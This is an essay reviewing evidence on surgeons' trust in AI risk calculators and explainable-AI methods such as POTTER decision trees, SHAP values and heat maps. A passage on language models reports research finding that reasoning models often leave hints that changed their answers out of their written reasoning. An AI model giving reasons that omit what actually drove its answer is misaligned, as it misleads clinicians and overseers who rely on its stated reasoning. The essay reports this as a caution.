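Attitudes to AI in general are a poor guide to what would persuade a surgeon to use a particular product. In *Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance*, Davidson, Ray and colleagues (2025) asked doctors about one tool, MySurgeryRisk. It uses a patient's electronic record to predict nine complications after surgery, including sepsis, kidney injury and death within 30 days. Developers at the University of Florida built it from the records of more than 60,000 patients.

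Twenty doctors at the same hospital took part, 16 from surgical specialties and four anaesthetists. In 11 interviews and small groups, they explained how they would assess an invented patient. They then watched a demonstration of the tool with made-up data and said what they thought of it.

Many of the surgeons' questions were about which variables the model used, how much weight each had, where the data came from, and what happened when parts of the record were missing or conflicted. One surgeon asked whether it would use a cholesterol result that was more than a year old. They had good reason to ask, because they often found errors in the histories and medication lists in the electronic record. Frailty and everyday fitness, which strongly influenced their own judgement, were not reliably recorded.

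But the surgeons did not always insist on understanding a model. The risk calculator they used most came from the American College of Surgeons' quality programme, known as NSQIP. One senior surgeon had read the papers on it, found them convincing and concluded, "okay, fine, I'll use this black box". The same surgeon said that a better understanding of the inputs would make the new tool easier to trust right away. Understanding how a new tool works might therefore make up for its short record of performance.

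The surgeons most often asked to add a personal dashboard comparing predicted complications with actual ones in their own patients. It would provide direct evidence of the aid's performance, but the example of the 50 patients shows how easily one surgeon's results could mislead. A dashboard pooling the whole department's results would be a better guide.

One group pointed out that the model had learned only from patients who had an operation, so it could not show what happened to those who did not. Participants generally thought software should not recommend for or against surgery. They preferred a risk estimate that also identified factors they could change before surgery, such as smoking or poorly controlled blood sugar.

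They wanted more detail about the variables behind each risk, but found the screen dense and thought it could be overwhelming under time pressure. They liked being able to open a single complication to see the data behind it, which keeps the detail hidden until someone wants it. None of them had used the tool for a real patient, so they may act differently in practice from what they said would earn their trust.

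### Using an aid to confirm a decision

The Florida doctors mostly used the NSQIP calculator for patients they already suspected were at high risk, partly because entering the data by hand was tedious. It confirmed their suspicion and gave them a number to show the family. When its figure did not match their experience, they often adjusted or overrode it, especially in emergencies. *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators in Emergency General Surgery* similarly reports that surgeons used calculators to check their own estimates and, when they already preferred one treatment, to persuade the patient. One said surgeons could use a calculator to "stack the deck against surgery" if they wanted to.

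This pattern matches the preference in the 2021–22 survey for checking decisions already made. Using an aid this way is a poor way to learn how reliable it is. The surgeon's trust may grow when the calculator's result matches their own judgement, even though both could be wrong for the same reason, such as an error in the notes. The surgeon can also easily dismiss a result that differs. Surgeons seldom use the calculator for patients who seem to be at low risk, for whom an unexpected warning would add most. Davidson and colleagues suggest that an automatic risk calculator could pick up some of these patients.

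### When numbers change estimates but not recommendations

An experiment with urologists shows how weakly a surgeon's view of the risk can be connected to the decision that follows. Two conference abstracts describe it: *Visual and numeric risk information reduces variation in surgeon risk perception* (2023) and *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior*. In May and June 2022, the researchers gave 333 urologists six written cases of prostate, kidney or bladder cancer, designed so that there were reasonable arguments both for and against surgery. They randomly assigned 118 to see the cases alone, 111 to see them with numerical risks from existing prediction tools, and 104 to see them with the risks displayed visually.

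The urologists estimated several risks for each patient, including death from cancer with and without surgery, death from other causes, and serious complications. Estimates varied less among those who saw the risk data, most clearly for death from other causes. The visual display reduced variation more than the numbers did only for the risk of a poor functional result, and only in three of the six cases.

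They also rated how strongly they would recommend surgery. The share in favour ranged from 19.2% to 68.8% across the cases, but did not differ significantly between the three groups for any case. In some cases, the data did affect how often they would arrange preoperative care or ask for clearance from a heart or lung specialist.

In terms of Lee and See's chain, the numbers influenced beliefs about the patient and some of the preparations, but had no detectable effect on the main decision. The researchers conclude that surgical decisions are strongly intuitive. In their follow-up, *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, "gist" means the overall impression a person takes from information, as opposed to the exact figure. Two surgeons who both put the risk of a serious complication at 12% may still disagree, because one considers that risk acceptable and the other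 does not.

Urologists may also have repeated a figure they had just read without believing it, which would narrow the estimates without changing the recommendations. In finely balanced cases, the patient's wishes may reasonably matter more than a few percentage points of risk. The comparison looked at the share who favoured surgery, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The experiment did not measure trust in the prediction tools, and it used written cases about planned cancer treatment. Still, it gives a reason not to judge an aid by whether surgeons' estimates move towards its own, because their recommendations may not change.

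### After an error

Surgeons have the most obvious reason to lose trust in an aid when they see it make a mistake, but how much they should lose depends on the kind of aid. If an overlay colours the bowel as pancreas, the surgeon should trust its labelling of the pancreas less in similar views. A surgeon who instead distrusts the whole overlay might switch it off and lose the outlines that were accurate. Risk estimates are harder to judge. Even if a calculator is accurate, one in twenty patients with a predicted 5% risk of death will die, so losing trust in it after a single death would be a natural reaction but a mistake.

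Many errors go unnoticed until somebody points them out. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a test in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery scenarios. The surgeons then saw reference answers written by experts and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way. Some of the faulty reasoning had evidently seemed plausible at first. The test did not measure whether surgeons trusted the models less on the next case.

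The surveys questioned surgeons only once, so they cannot show how quickly trust recovers after an error. Lee and See cite experiments with other kinds of automation in which some people's trust changed substantially with the system's capability, while other people's changed relatively little. Even for automated driving, where researchers can stage a malfunction in a simulator, *The more you know* (2019) reports that there is little research on how trust becomes calibrated.

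### A colleague's word and local results

Lee and See include reputation and gossip among the sources of trust, particularly for people with no direct experience of a system. Surgeons use their colleagues' judgement in this way. In the Florida study, one surgeon never calculated risk scores but read the ones that anaesthetists had put in their notes, and residents often relied on senior surgeons' estimates. A neurosurgery resident described relying on a senior colleague's estimate that a risk was under 1%, despite wondering whether the figure was made up.

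A respected colleague's support would therefore probably encourage surgeons to try an aid, but neither Davidson and colleagues nor Cobianchi and colleagues tested this. The effect on calibration would depend on what the colleague knew. Their recommendation would be much stronger evidence of the aid's performance if they had compared its predictions with 500 local outcomes than if they had found it helpful in three memorable cases.

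Local validation, or testing an aid on the hospital's own patients, gives better evidence than personal experience or reputation. If the calculator in the earlier example predicted a 5% risk of death for 500 patients whose true risk was 10%, the department would expect 25 deaths and see about 50, a difference too large to be chance. The check needs to be repeated because the match between predicted and actual risk can drift. Leivaditis and colleagues cite a study of 227,087 adults who had heart surgery in the UK, in which machine-learning models drifted less than the established score.

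An aid that explains its output still needs this kind of testing. Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unveiling the Algorithm* that a perfectly transparent model can still be biased or poorly validated, and that thorough testing and monitoring may justify trust in a model even if its explanations are coarse.

The effect of good test results on surgeons' trust is less clear. MySurgeryRisk had already undergone prospective validation (testing on new patients as they arrived), and in an earlier comparison it had predicted every complication except cardiovascular ones better than doctors did. The doctors in the Florida study still wanted to see how its predictions turned out for their own patients.

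## How interpretable models and explanations show their reasoning

The Florida surgeons wanted results from their own patients, and they also wanted to know which variables the software used and how much weight each one had. Developers can provide this information by building a model simple enough to read, or by adding a post hoc explanation to an opaque one.

The POTTER calculator (Predictive OpTimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) is an interpretable model that estimates the risk of death and of 18 complications after emergency surgery. According to Massachusetts General Hospital's *Predicting Surgical Risk Using Artificial Intelligence*, surgeons at the hospital and Harvard Medical School developed it with mathematicians from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

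### How POTTER's trees work

A conventional risk score adds up points, so a low level of albumin, a blood protein that falls in serious illness, raises every patient's score by the same amount. *Surgical Risk Is Not Linear* (2018), the paper that introduced POTTER, starts from the premise that risk factors do not simply add up. Low albumin may raise the risk much more for a frail patient of 85 than for a fit one of 40. A decision tree can allow for this because it sorts patients into groups with a series of questions that can differ from group to group.

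Older programs build a tree from the top down. They pick the question that best separates the patients who died from those who survived, then the best question within each resulting group, and never go back to change an earlier choice. This can produce a poor tree, because a question that separates patients badly on its own may work very well in combination with another. POTTER's developers used *optimal classification trees*, a method that chooses all the questions together. The program looks for the whole tree with the lowest value of

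error + α × number of splits

Here the error is the share of training patients the tree misclassifies, a split is a question that divides a group in two, and α is the penalty for each split. Suppose a tree with three splits misclassifies 8% of patients and a tree with seven splits misclassifies 7.5%. With α at 0.002, the error plus penalties is 0.080 + 0.006 = 0.086 for the smaller tree and 0.075 + 0.014 = 0.089 for the larger one, so the program chooses the smaller. With α at 0.001, the totals would be 0.083 and 0.082, so it would choose the larger. Without a penalty, the tree could keep splitting until each group held only a few patients, whose deaths were partly due to chance.

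At the end of each path is a group of past patients, and the predicted risk is the share of them who died. The following tree is invented and much smaller than POTTER's:

| Answers along the path | Past patients | Deaths | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in septic shock; albumin 30 g/L or more | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Not in septic shock; albumin under 30; aged under 80 | 2,000 | 160 | 8% |
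| Not in septic shock; albumin under 30; aged 80 or over | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| In septic shock; creatinine 180 µmol/L or less | 600 | 150 | 25% |
| In septic shock; creatinine over 180 | 200 | 100 | 50% |

An invented patient, an 82-year-old woman, has a perforated colon. She is not in septic shock (dangerously low blood pressure caused by infection), so the next factor is albumin. Hers is 26, so the next factor is age. This places her in the group of 500, with a predicted risk of death of 20%. Her creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is not needed because this tree uses it only for patients in shock.

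Her surgeon can check every step. For example, the albumin result might be two weeks old. The tree also does not include the cancer in her liver, so her true risk is probably higher. If she goes into shock while waiting for theatre, she moves to another branch, where age and albumin are no longer used and her risk is 25% or 50%, depending on her creatinine.

The path also exposes a weakness of trees, which is that their predictions can jump at a cut-off. If her albumin were 30, her predicted risk would drop from 20% to 2%, though a small change in one blood result doesn't reduce any patient's real risk tenfold. A surgeon who sees that her albumin is close to the cut-off can question the 20% estimate.

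The path shows exactly how the model reached its figure. It does not show why low albumin goes with a higher risk of death, or whether correcting the low albumin would help.

### How much of a real tree anyone can read

POTTER needs between 4 and 11 answers to predict a patient's risk of death. It is interpretable mainly in the sense that a surgeon can follow those steps for one patient. The whole tree could be far too large to read at the bedside. It would have 2,048 end points if every path took 11 questions, although the real number is lower because some paths are shorter.

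Researchers with more time can examine the rest, and sometimes they find something important. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Prescriptive Tool to Address Racial Disparities* (Gebran, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of tree to predict where patients with penetrating injuries, such as stab and gunshot wounds, would go after hospital. Among the 52,468 patients, 21.5% of White patients went on to further care such as rehabilitation, compared with 12.1% of Black patients. Race was the second most important factor in the tree. A clinician who saw only the predicted destination could easily have mistaken it for a judgement about medical need, when it partly reflected a disparity in past care.

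The team behind POTTER also built a related tool for injured patients, the Trauma Outcome Predictor (TOP). A screenshot in *Science fiction or clinical reality*, a review of AI in trauma care, shows TOP's branching, in which two patients with different consciousness scores get different further questions. Maurer, Bertsimas and colleagues (2021) derived TOP from data on 747,249 patients and tested it on another 186,804.

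### POTTER's record

Researchers mostly judge these tools by the *c-statistic*, the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the c-statistic equals the area under the curve, and guessing scores 0.5.

The developers built POTTER from 382,960 emergency operations recorded in the American College of Surgeons' quality programme. On patients from the following year, it scored 0.92 for predicting death, compared with 0.90 for the college's calculator, 0.89 for the Emergency Surgery Score and 0.87 for a standard grade of general fitness. TOP scored 0.94 for penetrating injuries and 0.88 for blunt ones.

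Later tests on smaller groups gave similar results. In Brazil, Ribeiro, Smaniotto and colleagues (2023) reported 0.89 for 194 patients in *The use of POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) calculator*, but only 20 patients died, so the plausible range was wide, from 0.79 to 0.98. They note that POTTER leaves out blood gases and scan results, which could affect a patient's risk. The American College of Surgeons' *POTTER Risk Calculator Is Accurate and User-Friendly for EGS Laparotomy Patients* (2024) summarises a study of 361 patients who had emergency abdominal surgery at two academic hospitals. Almost a quarter of them died, and POTTER scored 0.90.

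The model performs less well in older patients. Maurer, Chetlur and colleagues (2023) tested it on 29,366 patients aged 65 or over and found that the c-statistic fell from 0.84 at ages 65 to 74 to 0.71 at 85 and over. At 0.71, if one patient who died is paired with one who survived, the model gives the survivor the higher risk in nearly three pairs out of ten. An 88-year-old's path through the tree is just as readable as a younger patient's, so the surgeon could not tell from it that the estimate is less dependable.

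POTTER's developers, or people who work with them, did much of this testing. *Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk* (El Hechi, Maurer and colleagues, 2021) had nine authors, four of whom were affiliated with Interpretable AI, a company in Boston. These ties make outside tests more valuable, though they do not make the results wrong.

### POTTER against surgeons

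A surgeon's unaided prediction is often called *gestalt*, which *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* defines as combining the available information mentally, whether by conscious reasoning or as a gut feeling. El Moheb, Gebran and colleagues (2023) compared gestalt with POTTER in *Artificial intelligence versus surgeon gestalt in predicting risk of emergency general surgery*. They wrote up 150 real emergency patients as cases and randomly assigned 30 surgeons to predict the outcomes either unaided or after using POTTER, with 15 surgeons in each group.

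| Outcome | Surgeons alone | POTTER alone | Surgeons using POTTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.841 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| Dependence on a ventilator | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.834 |
| Bleeding needing transfusion | 0.735 | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Pneumonia | 0.753 | 0.837 | 0.803 |
| Septic shock | 0.820 | 0.816 | 0.712 |

In predicting death, the POTTER calculator alone scored 0.88, surgeons who used it scored 0.87, and surgeons who did not use it scored 0.84. De Simone mistakenly cites 0.88 against 0.84 as the improvement when clinicians used POTTER. The experiment also compared two different groups of surgeons rather than the same surgeons with and without the calculator.

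Surgeons who used the POTTER calculator predicted death, bleeding and pneumonia better than surgeons without it, but not as well as POTTER alone. They predicted ventilator dependence no better than the unaided surgeons, although POTTER alone did much better. For septic shock, they scored 0.71, while POTTER and the unaided surgeons each scored about 0.82. Combining two similarly accurate sources would not normally give a worse result than either one, so perhaps the surgeons misjudged when to follow POTTER. The difference could also be due to chance, since each group had 15 people.

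An independent team in Pittsburgh found no clear advantage for POTTER over surgeons. Huckaby, Dadashzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of Risk Estimation for Surgeons Versus Risk Calculators*, asked 17 surgeons to estimate the risks for their own patients just before operating. Across 150 patients, the c-statistic for death was 0.843 for the surgeons and 0.848 for POTTER. The surgeons were better at predicting kidney failure (0.801 against 0.722) but no better than chance at predicting abdominal infection, for which POTTER scored 0.625.

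The unaided surgeons predicted death almost equally well in both studies, so the results differ because POTTER did worse in Pittsburgh. With 23 deaths, that may be chance. But the hospital treats many transplant patients and patients transferred from elsewhere, and Huckaby and colleagues suggest that POTTER may miss important facts about them, such as a delay before transfer. Unlike the college's calculator, POTTER did not let a surgeon mark a patient's risk as higher than the estimate.

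A model with a good c-statistic can still give wrong percentages, because the c-statistic depends only on how the model ranks patients. If POTTER halved every patient's predicted risk, its c-statistic would stay the same. In Pittsburgh, POTTER's median predicted risk of death was 4.8%, while 15% of patients died. A median is a poor figure to compare with a death rate, so this gap does not establish that POTTER seriously underestimated the risk. If nine patients each have a 5% risk and a tenth has a 95% risk, the median is 5% although the expected death rate is 14%. A better check is to group patients by predicted risk and compare each group's average predicted risk with its death rate.

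### How SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs

Many models have no sequence of steps that a reader can follow from inputs to prediction. Lopes and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour over all patients, from local ones, which account for a single prediction. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is the best-known local method for numerical data. It uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. The players are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between a patient's predicted risk and a baseline, usually the average prediction.

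Suppose a model puts the baseline risk of death at 5%. High lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, raises it to 15%. Old age alone raises it to 9%, and the two together raise it to 25%. The 20 extra points have to be divided between lactate and age, but the effect of each depends on which comes first:

- Starting from the baseline, lactate adds 10 points (5 to 15). If age is already in, it adds 16 (9 to 25). The average is 13.
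- Age adds 4 points from the baseline (5 to 9) and 10 if lactate is already in (15 to 25). The average is 7.

SHAP therefore credits lactate with 13 points and age with 7, which add up to 20. The general formula for the credit given to input *i* is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, n is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in S. The first bracket is a weight, the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before input *i*. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when *i* is added to S. With two inputs, each weight is 1/2, which gives the simple averages above.

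The number of input combinations doubles with each extra input. Thirteen inputs have 8,192 combinations and 20 have more than a million, so for many models the software has to approximate the credit each input gets. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients, and the credits can change depending on which patients it uses.

A surgeon might use such a list to check a prediction against what they know about the patient. For example, bilirubin and C-reactive protein are among the main contributors in the perforated appendicitis model. Suppose the list shows that the model predicted perforation largely because of high bilirubin, but the surgeon knows that the patient has Gilbert's syndrome, a harmless inherited condition that raises bilirubin. The surgeon can then see that the prediction depends on a result with a cause other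 than perforation. A chest infection could likewise raise C-reactive protein.

It would be a mistake for the surgeon to then subtract bilirubin's share. In the lactate example, subtracting lactate's 13 points from 25% leaves 12%, but the model's prediction without high lactate is 9%. The credits do not show that lactate and age reinforce each other. A different model, in which lactate always added 13 points and age always added 7, would give this patient the same list. The list also does not mean that treating the high lactate would lower the patient's risk by 13 points.

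SHAP calculates its credits from the model's real outputs, so they reflect what the model produced but not the steps it took. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour for inputs close to a single patient's. Lopes and colleagues warn that small changes in the inputs can make LIME's results unstable.

### Heat maps on scans and video

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the result. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, builds this map from coarse grids that an image-reading network produces from the scan. Each grid records how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM calculates how much a slight change in each grid would change the network's final score, weights the grids accordingly, adds them together and stretches the result over the scan. The grids may be only seven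 squares by seven, so the coloured area is often much larger than the abnormality.

De Simone lists several small studies of networks that detect free air in the abdomen, a common sign of a perforated bowel, on X-rays. Suppose the heat map for such a network highlights a label showing that the X-ray came from a portable machine. Staff tend to use portable machines for the sickest patients, so the network may have learned to recognise the label instead of the air. A surgeon could see this at once and disregard the result.

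A heat map that highlights the right place is less informative. It may highlight the area just under the diaphragm, where free air collects, but it does not show whether the network detected free air or mistook a normal gas bubble in the stomach for it.

Some heat maps also reflect the model poorly. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods by replacing the learned settings of image networks with random ones, layer by layer. Grad-CAM's maps changed, as they should. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper-looking version, stayed much the same even after they randomized the network's later layers. Lopes and colleagues list Guided Grad-CAM among the methods developers use to make maps clearer, but those clearer maps may reflect the model less faithfully.

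A heat map also differs from the overlays in the operating theatre. When software outlines the pancreas, the outline shows what it has labelled, which the surgeon can compare with the tissue. Lopes and colleagues suggest that outlines and heat maps on the operating video help surgeons understand why a robotic instrument is targeting a structure, but an outline does not explain why the software applied the label.

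### Estimates of uncertainty

An estimate of a model's uncertainty can be as useful to a surgeon as an explanation of its prediction. *Monte Carlo dropout* is one way to get this estimate from a neural network. During training, developers often switch off a random share of the network's units (its small calculating elements) at each step so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them. This switching normally stops once the network is in use, but Monte Carlo dropout continues it. The software runs the same patient's data through the network perhaps 50 times, gets slightly different predictions, and reports their average and spread.

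Two patients might both have an average predicted risk of 20%, but one patient's predictions might range from 17% to 23% and the other's from 5% to 45%. The surgeon then has good reason to rely less on the second estimate and to seek another opinion or test. A readable decision path or a list of SHAP values would not show how widely the predictions vary.

The spread in predictions comes from running thinned-out versions of the network, but it depends partly on how many units the developers choose to switch off. More importantly, every version was trained on the same data. If the hospital's records routinely missed deaths after discharge, all 50 predictions would be too low, yet they might agree closely. The outcome can also be uncertain when the spread is narrow, as when all the predictions put a patient's risk near 50%.

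Repeated runs also take time. The gastrectomy overlay needs about 32 milliseconds per video frame, so 50 runs one after another would take 1.6 seconds, which is too long for live video unless the computer can do many runs at once. There would be plenty of time to run a risk calculator repeatedly before surgery.

### A language model's written reasons

A language model can produce an explanation in ordinary prose, which is the easiest kind to read. When asked whether a patient needs an urgent operation, it might cite a rising white cell count, tenderness on examination and the absence of blood-thinning drugs. The surgeon can check each of these against the notes, and if the drug chart lists warfarin, a blood thinner, the advice is based partly on an error.

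A language model produces its reasons in the same way as the rest of its answer, by generating likely text. They are not a record of the calculation behind the recommendation. In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers at Anthropic added hints to exam-style questions to test whether models would mention them in their written reasoning. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, and the questions were not about surgery. Still, a note in a patient's record that a senior doctor suspects appendicitis might sway a recommendation in the same way, while the written reasons mention only the blood tests and the scan.

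Lopes and colleagues conclude that language models such as ChatGPT do not count as explainable AI. The reasons these models give can still be useful in the way a colleague's argument is, because a surgeon can judge whether the facts are right and support the conclusion. But if the text leaves out a factor, the surgeon cannot infer that it did not affect the model's answer.

### The dispute over readable models and proven accuracy

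Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, criticized post hoc explanations in her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that an explanation cannot match an opaque model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some patients, and the user cannot tell which. Opaque models also make it hard to combine a prediction with facts the model did not use, such as the liver cancer in the example of the 82-year-old. Rudin recommends using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and denies that this usually makes predictions worse.

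Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued the same year in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine should put proven accuracy first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium for mood disorders without fully understanding why it helps. Some treatments with convincing explanations have turned out useless or harmful. The Florida surgeon who accepted the college's calculator as a "black box" after reading the papers on it reasoned in much the same way. London also worries that people will mistake a readable model's associations for causes.

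In a well-known case from outside surgery, researchers in the 1990s built models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. One model, a readable set of rules, predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. These patients had in fact died less often, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment had worked. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. The researchers had also trained a more accurate neural network, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same rule, and others that nobody could see.

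Rudin's side can cite the case as evidence that reading a model can reveal a danger that accuracy figures miss. A defender of London can reply that the model accurately predicted death under the care patients were then receiving, and that the danger came from using it for a different decision. Testing how patients fare when the model is used for that decision should expose the problem. Someone could misuse POTTER in a similar way by treating its estimated risk of death after surgery as a reason not to operate.

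The comparison with drugs has a weakness. Regulators accept aspirin and lithium because trials showed what happened to patients who took them. De Simone found no prospective study of how POTTER or TOP affects patients' outcomes, so by London's standard even the best-tested calculators in emergency surgery lack some of the evidence they need. A calculator's accuracy can also change with a hospital's patients and the quality of its records, whereas a drug's composition stays the same.

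Rudin assumes that someone who can follow a model's steps will notice when they go wrong, but that depends on how people respond to explanations in practice. Still, a model's good average record gives a surgeon with final authority little help in deciding whether to override its advice for one patient. Readable steps at least give the surgeon something to compare with the patient's notes, and they can provide the reviewable basis that some laws and regulators require.

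### What readability costs in accuracy

Readable models often lose little accuracy when predicting from tables of ages, diagnoses and blood results. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia problem with a newer kind of readable model, which matched the opaque methods they compared it with. In *Development and validation of machine learning models to identify high-risk surgical patients* (2018), Corey, Kashyap and colleagues turned electronic records into 194 clinical features for predicting complications after surgery. They describe lasso regression as both high-performing and interpretable. It drops the least useful inputs and gives each remaining one a visible weight. Users of their online calculator enter only nine items.

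Giving a model more information does not reliably make it more accurate. In trauma, *Science fiction or clinical reality* reports that models using basic facts such as vital signs and injuries predicted survival with 89% to 97% accuracy. Models that added laboratory results, scans and existing scores ranged from 82% to 98%. The review suggests that some of the complex models had fitted their training data too closely. These figures are only indirect evidence about interpretability, because they come from different studies of different patients and a model with few inputs can still be opaque.

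POTTER, which its developers often present as both more accurate and more transparent, outperformed a doctor's fitness grade, a points system and a conventional statistical calculator in 2018. None of these was an opaque machine-learning model, so the comparison shows that a decision tree can improve on older methods but not that it is as accurate as a neural network.

Interpretable models are harder to build for images. A decision tree can split patients by whether albumin is below 30, but no short list of rules about individual pixels will find a bile duct. Rudin and her colleagues have built image networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples from the training data, so a user can see which examples a result depends on. A surgeon could look at such a comparison while studying a scan before an operation. During surgery, the surgeon would rarely have time, and would still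 have to check an overlay against the tissue.

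## Whether explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad

Rudin assumes that people who see a model's reasoning will notice its mistakes. Developers assume much the same when they attach SHAP lists or heat maps to opaque models. Experiments can test this assumption. If it is correct, clinicians who see an explanation should follow right advice more often, and wrong advice less often, than clinicians who see only the advice.

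A rise in average trust does not show that explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad. Suppose a surgeon gets advice on 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the advice is right in 80 of them. Each cell in this table of invented numbers gives the result for advice alone, then for advice with an explanation.

| | Advice right (80 cases) | Advice wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon follows it | Appropriate reliance: 56, then 64 | Commission error: 10, then 16 |
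| Surgeon rejects it | Algorithm aversion: 24, then 16 | Correct rejection: 10, then 4 |

With the explanation, the surgeon follows the advice 80 times instead of 66, and would probably report more trust in it. Correct decisions, which come from following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, rise slightly from 66 (56 + 10) to 68 (64 + 4). But the surgeon no longer tells good advice from bad, following 80% of both, whereas without the explanation they followed 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice.

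A proper test therefore needs all four cells. It also needs to record the surgeon's opinion before the advice appears, as Barone and colleagues' definitions require. Few studies are large enough to fill the cells well. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) found 31 studies in which people evaluated explanations from clinical decision aids, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians. Over 80% of the studies used post hoc methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, so there is much less evidence about readable models like POTTER.

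### An experiment with neurosurgeons

At least one experiment with surgeons comes close to this design. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents. The neurosurgeons looked at MRI scans of gliomas, a family of brain tumours, and decided whether each was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade tumour. Surgeons use this judgement when choosing between extensive removal, a biopsy and watchful waiting.

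Each surgeon assessed up to 25 scans and answered three times for each, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing a heat map. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans, and the surgeons had seen its test results beforehand. Their average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with the heat map as well. The additional gain with the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance.

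The counts of correct decisions show what lay behind those averages:

| Surgeons' correct decisions | AI right (670 decisions) | AI wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 576 (86%) | 50 (56%) |
| With the AI's answer | 612 (91%) | 42 (47%) |
| With the answer and heat map | 616 (92%) | 43 (48%) |

The AI's answer led surgeons to correct 36 mistakes and to abandon 8 correct answers. The heat map did little to undo the harm. Surgeons changed 13 decisions after seeing it. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned its answer three times and adopted it twice. When the AI was right, they adopted its answer six times and abandoned it twice.

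Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the surgeons may have been reluctant to change their minds again after seeing the heat map, because they had already answered twice. All 89 decisions made with wrong advice involved the same three scans, so other scans might have given a different result. The surgeons worked online, had no information about the patients beyond the scans, and did not have to decide whether to operate.

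Before showing each heat map, the researchers asked whether the surgeon wanted an explanation. Two-thirds of the surgeons wanted one for fewer than 30% of their scans, and they were more likely to want one when the AI had disagreed with them. Focusing on disagreements is an efficient use of time, but in 39 of the 89 decisions where the AI was wrong, the surgeon had already made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to prompt a second look.

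### Heat maps and displayed confidence in other specialties

The best-known earlier trial tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rather than surgeons. In this randomised study, published in JAMA in 2023 by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, participants diagnosed written cases of acute breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% unaided. An ordinary AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps accompanied the predictions. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps. The heat maps might have alerted clinicians to the bias, but the improvement of about two points with the biased model could have been due to chance.

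Later experiments have tried other kinds of explanation. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) studied 94 radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, including 54 students. Each participant looked at three examinations of an arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. They judged the images unaided, then saw heat maps, and finally saw whether the AI had found an abnormality, with its percentage confidence. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

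| Accuracy (%) | Unaided | After heat map | After yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3 | 40.8 | 57.3 |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0 | 53.3 | 49.4 |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5 | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.3 |

When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell over the two steps by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 points among qualified radiographers. More than half of the students' fall came after the heat map. Rainey and colleagues report statistically significant changes only for examinations where the AI was right and for those with an abnormality, so the evidence for the students' fall is only suggestive. In examinations with an abnormality, accuracy across both groups dropped from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heat map, then rose to 72.4% after the yes-or-no answer.

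This was a harsh test of an explanation, because the participants saw the heat map before they knew what the AI had concluded and had to guess what the colours meant. Many also used phones or home computers, which may be why their unaided accuracy was so low. A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for counting decisions. Reported trust fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 in both groups, yet by the final step both groups had still lost accuracy on the examinations the AI got wrong.

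Showing the AI's confidence did not protect against wrong answers when that confidence was misplaced. For one examination with an abnormality, the AI gave the wrong answer with 99.3% confidence.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, looked at confidence more closely. They asked 28 American clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images without the AI, then ten with each of four kinds of AI output, always in the same order: the AI's answer; its answer with a probability for each diagnosis; the same information with an outline of the suspected tumour; and an outline with areas of high and low confidence. The AI was right about 81% of the time.

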